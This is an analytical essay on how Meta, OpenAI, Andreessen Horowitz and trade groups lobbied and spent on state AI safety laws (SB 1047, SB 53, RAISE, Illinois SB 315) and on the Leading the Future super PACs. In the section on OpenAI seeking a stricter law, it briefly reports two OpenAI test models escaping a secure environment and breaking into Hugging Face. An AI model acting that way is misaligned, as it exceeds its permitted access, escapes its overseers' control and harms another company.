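Comparing Meta's behavior at two times avoids a problem with comparing rival labs, or a lab's managers and staff, who never have quite the same stake in a bill. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its best AI models and opposed SB 1047, partly because of how the bill would affect open developers. By the spring of 2026 it was keeping its best model closed and had put $65 million into committees that backed state candidates friendly to the industry. If Meta had opposed such laws only to protect open weights, its opposition should have weakened once it stopped publishing its best models.

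### What SB 1047 would have asked of an open developer

A closed developer can keep correcting its mistakes after release, and each correction would help persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. Meta would have had to take all its precautions before publishing its model, including those against later fine-tuning by others. It also earned nothing from most downloads, so new users added to its legal risk without adding to its revenue.

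The bill would have covered Meta's next model but not its existing ones. Meta reported that it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, published on July 23, 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the bill's threshold. The training took roughly 31 million chip-hours, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. A successor trained with three times the computing would have met both of the bill's conditions.

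Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he supported the goal of developing the most capable models safely but criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for putting "unrealistic obligations on open source providers."

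The complaint about standards was awkward for Meta because a month earlier, at the summit in Seoul, the company had promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The complaint about open source was stronger, especially in June, before Wiener softened the bill.

Organizations with very different finances from Meta's shared this concern. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on August 8 with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They supported the bill's aims but wanted changes "so that it does not harm the open-source community." Meta's lobbyists had therefore not simply invented the objection. But Meta's letter was selective. Local News Matters (2024) noted that Meta, Google and Microsoft all said little in their long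 letters to lawmakers about the bill's whistleblower protections, which had nothing to do with open weights.

Opponents also used Meta as evidence that companies would withhold their models from California. In her August letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. The decision showed that Meta was willing to leave a large market without a product. But the European dispute was mainly about training AI on people's personal data, so it was weak evidence of how Meta would respond to safety tests.

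### Why Meta gave Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the strategy in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay he published the same day as Llama 3.1. Some of his reasons were about the public good. In a passage that LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes, he wrote that open models would spread AI's benefits around the world and ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies." He also argued that open models would be safer, because more people could inspect them and well-funded institutions could use the same technology to hold off attackers.

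Zuckerberg was equally frank about what Meta would gain. He did not want to depend on a rival's platform again, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones and rules. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* reported that he called this experience a "major reason" for his interest in open models. If Meta had built its products on OpenAI's models, OpenAI could have raised the price or changed the terms.

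Zuckerberg also expected openness to make AI cheaper for Meta. The company had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them. Llama could save it money in the same way, as outside programmers found faults in the model and chipmakers adjusted their hardware to run it well. Hypothetically, if Meta spent $10 billion a year on running AI models and outsiders' improvements cut that by 5 percent, it would save $500 million a year, several times the cost of training the largest Llama 3.1 model.

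Meta made its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it very little in lost sales. A free Llama did hurt the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, which made their money by selling access to their models. The license also protected Meta by requiring companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission, which in practice affected only a handful of its largest competitors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, had already objected to the restrictions on Llama 2 in 2023.

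Marc Andreessen had been on Meta's board since 2008, and many of the startups in the portfolio of his firm, a16z, could build on Llama for free. The firm's defense of open models in 2024 therefore suited both Meta and his fund. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so Andreessen's board seat does not show that he set the company's policy.

That control also means Zuckerberg, like Musk at xAI, could have followed his beliefs at his company's expense. In 2024 he didn't have to, because his beliefs about openness and Meta's commercial interests both favored opposing SB 1047. His opposition is therefore very weak evidence of which mattered more.

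### Yann LeCun's separate objection

Fortune (2024) listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the bill's prominent critics. He had a reason to oppose it that did not depend on open weights, because he considered catastrophic risk from AI speculative. He disagreed on this with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. He thought language models could not plan or understand the physical world. In May 2024 he wrote that before anyone worried urgently about controlling AI smarter than people, researchers needed some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. He also doubted that a chatbot gave an attacker much more help than a search engine did.

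LeCun's argument works better against predictions of AI takeover than against SB 1047. A model can write malicious code without being smarter than a cat in his sense. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, so if he was right about search engines, Meta's models would have passed. The tests would still have cost money, and LeCun also objected on principle to regulating research and development.

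He was probably sincere. He had said such things for years, including to close colleagues who disagreed, and he was famous enough not to need Meta's salary. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and he then founded a startup to build AI that learns how the physical world works. The startup gave him a new stake in AI, so his departure doesn't show whether he would change his mind without one.

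By then Meta no longer talked about AI as LeCun did. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that "superintelligence", AI that surpasses people, was within reach, and acknowledged that it would bring new dangers. LeCun's skepticism may have influenced Meta's response to SB 1047, but it cannot explain what the company did after its chief executive publicly took the opposite view.

### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg promised in 2024 to keep Meta's models open "generation after generation". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which was close to what SB 1047's supporters had wanted from the company. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took his statement as a sign that Meta might scale back its openness.

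He gave safety as the reason, but the business had also changed. Developers had received Llama 4 poorly in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. It then spent heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On April 8, 2026, Meta announced the group's first model in *Introducing Muse Spark* and did not release the weights. At first it used Muse Spark mostly in its own products and gave only selected partners access. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

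Zuckerberg argued for openness again in August (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). But when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that the European Union's exemption for open-source AI does not cover frontier models, so Meta could not have avoided Europe's strictest duties by publishing the weights.

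Two releases in October clarified Meta's new policy of keeping its best models closed while still releasing open weights for others. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated October 12, introduced the company's "most capable models", available at first only through its programming interface and its coding tool. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model that anyone could download, under a license with some commercial limits. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.

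This pattern fits commercial interest fairly well. Once Meta had subscriptions to sell, a free copy of its best model would have competed with them, and it published a weaker one instead. Safety could also explain the pattern, since Meta would most regret the misuse of its most capable model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and checked it against the company's own thresholds for the most severe risks before releasing it. In 2024, Sherman had called the obligations on open developers unrealistic. Two years later, Meta was voluntarily doing a good part of what SB 1047 would have required, although without an outside auditor or court enforcement.

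### Four political committees

Meta began its largest investment in elections while it was moving away from open-weight models. In August 2025 it announced a California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. On September 23 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project to support state-level candidates of both parties outside California. Brian Baker, a veteran Republican operative, and a Democratic consulting firm would run the project, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Two smaller committees followed in November, one for each party.

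Committees of this kind that work only on state elections report to the Internal Revenue Service. ProPublica's *California*, a collection of those filings, shows that the American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million on September 24, the day after its launch. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow* cover the two partisan committees. The figures for the California committee and for all refunds are from The New York Times, as cited in Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

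| Committee | Candidates it supports | Received | Refunded to Meta, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Both parties | $45 million | $22 million |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California state candidates | $20 million | $3 million |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | $2.75 million, early 2026 | None reported |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | $2.75 million, early 2026 | None reported |

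Adding the rows together would probably count some money twice. The American Technology Excellence Project gave about $6 million to other political organizations, including two payments of $2 million on February 17, 2026, so it was probably the source of most or all of the partisan committees' money. If so, Meta's total was $65 million, or $40 million after the refunds.

The partisan committees spent slowly at first, with Forge the Future spending $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow $694,332 by the end of March. A Meta-backed committee, probably Forge the Future, spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the legislature and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, as The Texas Tribune reported. In California, Meta's committee spent about the same amount to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. Meta and Google funded another super PAC that worked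 on California legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

When Meta launched the national committee, Brian Rice, a vice president for public policy at the company, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in a statement quoted by Quartz. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress, but Meta could have funded a federal super PAC. It chose statehouses because legislators there were writing the rules. Meta also spent $7.1 million on lobbying in Washington in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company and nearly $80,000 a day, according to Fortune (2026).

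### Other reasons for Meta to spend

Much of this money may have had little to do with AI safety bills, so it may not show that Meta kept opposing them after its reason for doing so was gone.

Pressure over child safety was one likely reason. In August 2025, the month Meta announced its California committee, Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Meta removed the passage. TechNet and other trade groups that count Meta as a member fought a California bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, and Newsom vetoed it that October. Bowden (2025) noted in *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* that the national committee's declared aims included keeping parents in charge of how children use AI apps. This aim puts the responsibility on parents rather than Meta, although it sounds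 protective.

On its page about political engagement, Meta complains that lawmakers around the world are passing a "patchwork" of laws to protect teenagers online, much as Rice complained about AI rules. It wants app stores to check users' ages and get parents' approval, which would leave most of the work to Apple and Google. It also wants to preserve Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta's request for new duties on its competitors suggests that it does not oppose regulation on principle.

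Meta also had a commercial interest in data centers. It trained Muse Wonder at a site that draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and it owns data center campuses in Texas, where officials were arguing about the industry's water use. Anastasakos reported that the committees were especially active in states considering AI laws or a halt to new data centers. Meta says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. The $65 million campaign equals less than a tenth of one percent of even $100 billion, so a few delayed building permits could easily have cost Meta more.

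The dates also make Meta's motives harder to infer. The Texas primaries were in March 2026, a month before Meta released its first closed Muse model, so some of the best-documented spending came while the company's published models were still open. The refunds came in July and August, around the time Zuckerberg renewed his case for open weights. If fear for open weights had driven the spending, he should have wanted more of it then. A Meta spokesperson described the refunds only as "adjustments".

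Meta's refusal in July 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI bears more directly on the question. The refusal came less than two weeks before Zuckerberg's warning about what to open-source. The code dealt directly with catastrophic risk, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed it. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the underlying law. The code also covered copyright, so the refusal is not a clean test either, but it shows Meta resisting safety commitments that its rivals with closed models accepted.

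Zuckerberg's stated beliefs have changed less than his products. He warned against concentrated power in 2024, and in August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and criticized other developers for their talk of doom. Someone who believed this could oppose safety bills whether or not his own company published its weights. But two months later he offered Meta's most powerful model only as a service, on terms that Meta can change at any time, which leaves its customers in the position he had resented as a customer of Apple.

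## Reactions to the milder laws in California and New York

In 2025 California and New York passed AI safety laws that required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. People who had opposed SB 1047 because of its cost or drafting had less reason to oppose these laws, but those who thought government should stay out of AI development altogether still had reason to do so.

### What the two laws require

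After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic critic, was one of its three leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener used some of its recommendations in SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators.

SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects its models' weights. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.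 A smaller company that passes the computing threshold must report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much danger is too much. A company could therefore keep every promise in a weak framework and legally release a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The final text, which the law firm Davis Polk describes, takes effect in January 2027.

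| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required, in more detail |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
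| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
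| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under either the California or the New York law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

Legislators weakened SB 53 during 2025 to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

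### Who still opposed SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. In a letter that the committee reproduced, the company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said it would formalize what Anthropic and several rivals already did. The bill therefore required little change from Anthropic. The company also argued that without a law, labs might cut back their safety programs to compete, so it stood to benefit from a law that prevented its rivals from doing so.

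OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z and Y Combinator are missing from the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. Most of the public opposition came from trade groups. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some organizations might not have had time to react to the latest amendments, which were only days old.

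The last three groups wrote a joint letter whose main complaint was that SB 53 left out small companies, which might also build dangerous models. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The complaint was surprising because a year earlier, opponents had mostly warned that SB 1047 would crush small companies. The trade groups called their view consistent with their position on SB 1047, and they could cite Newsom's working group, which had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The objection was reasonable, but it also suited their largest members, who would rather not be the only companies with duties under the law.

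In the letter, the groups also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. One would expect such specific requests from people who object to a bill on its merits. But legislators had already removed the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90%, and the groups now called $1 million excessive for a paperwork error. They may have sincerely thought so, but negotiators who only wanted the cheapest possible law would have behaved the same way.

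Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, argued that SB 53 would put startups at a disadvantage, a weak complaint because the law spares nearly all of them. His broader objection was that states should punish harmful uses of AI and "not dictate how technologists build technology." Anjney Midha took the same position for the firm in 2024. Someone who holds this view will oppose any law that regulates developers, even one that costs them little.

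### OpenAI's letter and its subpoenas

OpenAI asked for a way around California's bill instead of opposing it openly. In August 2025, it requested that federal or European safety commitments count as compliance. In the letter making this request, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) warned Newsom against creating a version of the California Environmental Quality Act for AI. Many Californians blame that law for making construction slow and expensive.

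He also wrote that the European code, which OpenAI had just announced it would sign, "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California." If so, SB 53 would have added little to OpenAI's costs, and the company was probably concerned about what other states might do next. In a post about the letter, OpenAI counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year.

Legislators gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of California's, but only if they are at least as strict, and signing an agreement is not enough.

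OpenAI's dealings with the bill's supporters were rougher. In August 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and was co-sponsoring SB 53, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In October, Calvin said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoenas had been in the news since early September, when Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* mentioned them in its headline.

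OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied to Calvin that the company had wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk.

That is a plausible reason to ask about Encode's donors, but hardly one to ask for messages about a state safety bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported SB 53 but had taken no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI may have been so preoccupied with Musk that it suspected all its critics of working for him. Whatever the reason, it questioned some of the bill's main advocates while they were negotiating over it.

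### How the RAISE Act lost its strictest parts

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing, regardless of revenue. It also covered companies that used a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

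In New York, a governor can ask for changes to a bill that has passed and sign it once legislators agree to them. Hochul used this power in December to cross out the entire text of the RAISE Act. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Hochul's replacement text copied SB 53 with minimal changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave much the same account, citing sources.

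Legislators won back some provisions in about ten days of negotiation. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required developers to describe their precautions in detail, and created a state office to oversee AI. They did not restore the ban on releasing unsafe models or the test based on computing costs.

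Several groups had pressed Hochul to weaken or reject the bill:

- NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two trade groups, asked for a veto. Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.
- The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, had spent more than $300,000 in New York that year against AI regulation, Lapowsky reported. It also sent New Yorkers text messages urging them to oppose the bill.
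- Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied for the veto of SB 1047, opposed RAISE for months and held a fundraiser for Hochul.
- Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade association, held one too. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, noted that it had asked for a bill more like California's.
- Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying money in the state on bills like RAISE, as Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found.

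The super PAC Leading the Future also released its first advertisement against the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, the same week Hochul sent her changes. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. But the bill's supporters raised money for her as well, including $250,000 at an event Bores held. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Hochul justified her changes in her signing memorandum by writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

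That explanation fits the ban on releasing unsafe models, since "unreasonable risk" is vague. It doesn't fit the lower fines or the change from computing costs to revenue, because $100 million in computing costs is at least as specific as $500 million in revenue. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the association had preferred some of the original wording. The industry's lobbying probably moved her closer to its position, but nobody has shown that any company dictated the text.

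The revenue test mattered most to companies with large investments and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, the a16z-backed lab that raised $1 billion before it had a product, could have trained a very powerful model without taking on the main duties. Large developers gained nothing from this exemption, and their trade groups had complained about a similar one in California. Venture investors and the biggest AI companies had different commercial interests on this point.

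On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC called the law's alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the signed version.

### Audits and a liability shield in Illinois

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI supported two very different bills in Illinois. The first, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability if a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have lost this protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published a safety plan. PPC Land pointed out that a developer could skip the plan for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

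Reports of industry support for SB 3444 concern one company, OpenAI. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) names no other developer as a backer. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill on safety plans and child protection. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that SB 3444 required very little of developers in return for almost total protection from liability for extreme events.

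The liability shield OpenAI wanted in Illinois could have been worth much more to a developer than avoiding any fine under the new state laws, since it would have removed nearly all liability for the largest disasters governed by Illinois law. Concern about conflicting state rules can't explain why OpenAI wanted it, because a shield in one state doesn't make the rules uniform across states.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It mostly follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that no certified auditors or agreed auditing methods existed yet.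 A representative of TechNet complained to legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to the Springfield Business Journal.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors only have to check whether a developer kept its own promises. This objection would be serious if they had to decide whether a model was safe. The center did worry that some companies' promises are too vague to audit. It also noted that New York had dropped a similar requirement from RAISE after months of negotiations.

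OpenAI's two endorsements are easy to reconcile if the company was mainly concerned with cost. An audit of its paperwork is a small, predictable expense, while a lawsuit after a disaster could be ruinous. By June, however, OpenAI had rejected blanket protection from liability in its plan for a federal law, so it had at least stopped asking for such protection publicly.

### When OpenAI asked for a stricter law

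In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although SB 53 did not require it to. The law counts a loss of control as a serious incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and that limit was probably one of the concessions legislators made to the bill's opponents.

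On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for behavior such as breaking into another company's systems, and to protect them better throughout development. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that no other major lab had asked for changes, and that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. In September Lehane listed the law among those OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning the delay, though Calvin had already called a similar claim "a little funny".

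The request may have served OpenAI's commercial interests. It had already adopted stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a new rule would have put a similar burden on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could become a "moat" that keeps out newer competitors, but that they might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The rules would have done little to keep out newer competitors at first, because SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The rivals most affected would have been Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI.

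It is at least as likely that OpenAI changed its mind. It had just learned that its models could attack another company before they were released, and people who object to a bill on its merits should change their position when the evidence changes. The timing also complicates this explanation, because the company was being heavily criticized for the break-in and obviously needed to look responsible.

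The two bills Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulate AI auditors, but California did not make audits mandatory that year. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state approves independent organizations to assess AI models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Both were among the four bills that OpenAI endorsed that day.

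### Cost, precedent and fifty different laws

Opposition did shrink as the bills asked for less, but mostly among the AI developers.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Later laws in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said its benefits likely outweighed its costs | Supported it | Supported both |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for a way around it, then supported it after the signing | Supported both, RAISE as signed |
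| Google and Meta | Opposed it | Registered no position | Lobbied on bills like RAISE |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticized it | Backed a group that fought RAISE |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed it | Opposed it | Opposed both |
| TechNet and CCIA | Opposed it | Opposed it unless amended | Objected to the Illinois audits |

Commercial interest and an objection on the merits explain OpenAI's shift about equally well, because the provisions it avoided were both the most expensive and the most disputed. The shift is much less consistent with the company's 2024 argument that frontier safety belonged to the federal government, since SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 are all state laws on frontier safety.

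Andreessen Horowitz had much less to lose from SB 53 than from SB 1047. Of its best-known investments, perhaps only OpenAI and xAI were likely to be subject to SB 53's main duties, and a $1 million fine would barely affect the value of either. McCune's criticism is therefore some evidence of conviction, though criticizing a law takes little effort. The group that the firm backed spent its money in New York, where the bill still included the release ban and the larger fines. Spending there is consistent with both protecting investments and trying to stop the law most likely to slow AI down.

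The firm's critics and its allies agreed that more laws would follow SB 53. Bores called it "merely a first step" when Hochul signed RAISE, and Illinois added audits within seven months. An investor who opposed SB 53 for fear of later laws was right to expect them. But he could have feared them because they would cost him money or because he thought they would hold back human progress.

The concern about fifty different state laws applies only weakly to these three, because a developer's compliance costs depend mainly on the strictest state, not on the number of states. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in New York and Illinois and is well ahead of California's. It can also publish one framework that satisfies all three laws, since none requires what another prohibits. Extra paperwork and the chance that three attorneys general will interpret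 the same words differently still add costs, but these are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

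## The super PAC Leading the Future and what its money bought

In August 2025, several opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those who wanted stricter regulation. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave more than 90 percent of the money that the network's super PACs reported receiving.

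### A network modeled on the crypto industry's

In a press release published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China take the lead in AI or make it harder to spread AI's benefits. It planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Supporters named in the release included a16z, the Brockmans, Ron Conway, the search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data analytics company Palantir. The stated aims are consistent with both accelerationist conviction and an investor's interest in protecting a portfolio.

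Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz had been among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, also worked for Fairshake. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, backing friendly candidates in both parties and attacking a few critics, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Part of Fairshake's influence came from fear, because legislators who see a colleague lose may avoid the subject even if nobody spends money in their own districts.

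Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs issue ads and does not have to disclose its donors. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in October 2026 for candidates who support data centers.

### Money pledged, raised and spent

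The network announced much larger sums than its super PACs reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Commitments the network announced at its launch |
| $125 million | The network's own count of what all its groups raised in 2025 |
| More than $140 million | The network's own count by April 2026 |
| $80.8 million | Contributions its super PACs reported for the 2026 elections |
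| $37.6 million | What those super PACs spent for or against candidates |
| Just over $20 million | What they had left after the elections |

The 2025 figure comes from NOTUS (2026), and the April figure from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC records, gives the totals for contributions and campaign spending. Almost $60 million of the $140 million does not appear in the super PACs' reported contributions. Some of it may have gone to Build American AI or to state committees, and some may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid.

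Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the August money came from A16Z Capital Management LLC, part of their firm, and was credited half to each founder, though news reports usually describe the two men's contributions as personal gifts. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in September 2025.

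The other named supporters gave far less. Perplexity gave $100,000, and Conway gave $500,000. The main super PAC's 2025 filing does not list Lonsdale as a contributor, although the network described him as a major donor that year. He may have given to an affiliate that keeps its donors secret.

### OpenAI and its president's gifts

*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had promised a second $25 million from the Brockmans in the first quarter of 2026, but the money never arrived. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC was distracting them and that he had no plans to give more.

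Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate. It described the Brockmans' support as personal and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

That statement left out some history. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles believed he had also picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organization denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say".

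Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had given any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, although OpenAI said the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either. Outsiders can't check these denials because the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. OpenAI admits that the network's founders consulted Lehane, but that doesn't show he directed the network afterward.

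OpenAI's employees seem to have taken the connection seriously. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and Lovely (2026) credited them with Brockman's decision in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. They probably influenced Brockman, but he may also have had doubts of his own. He had missed the March deadline for the second gift before the meeting, and he said in May that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending.

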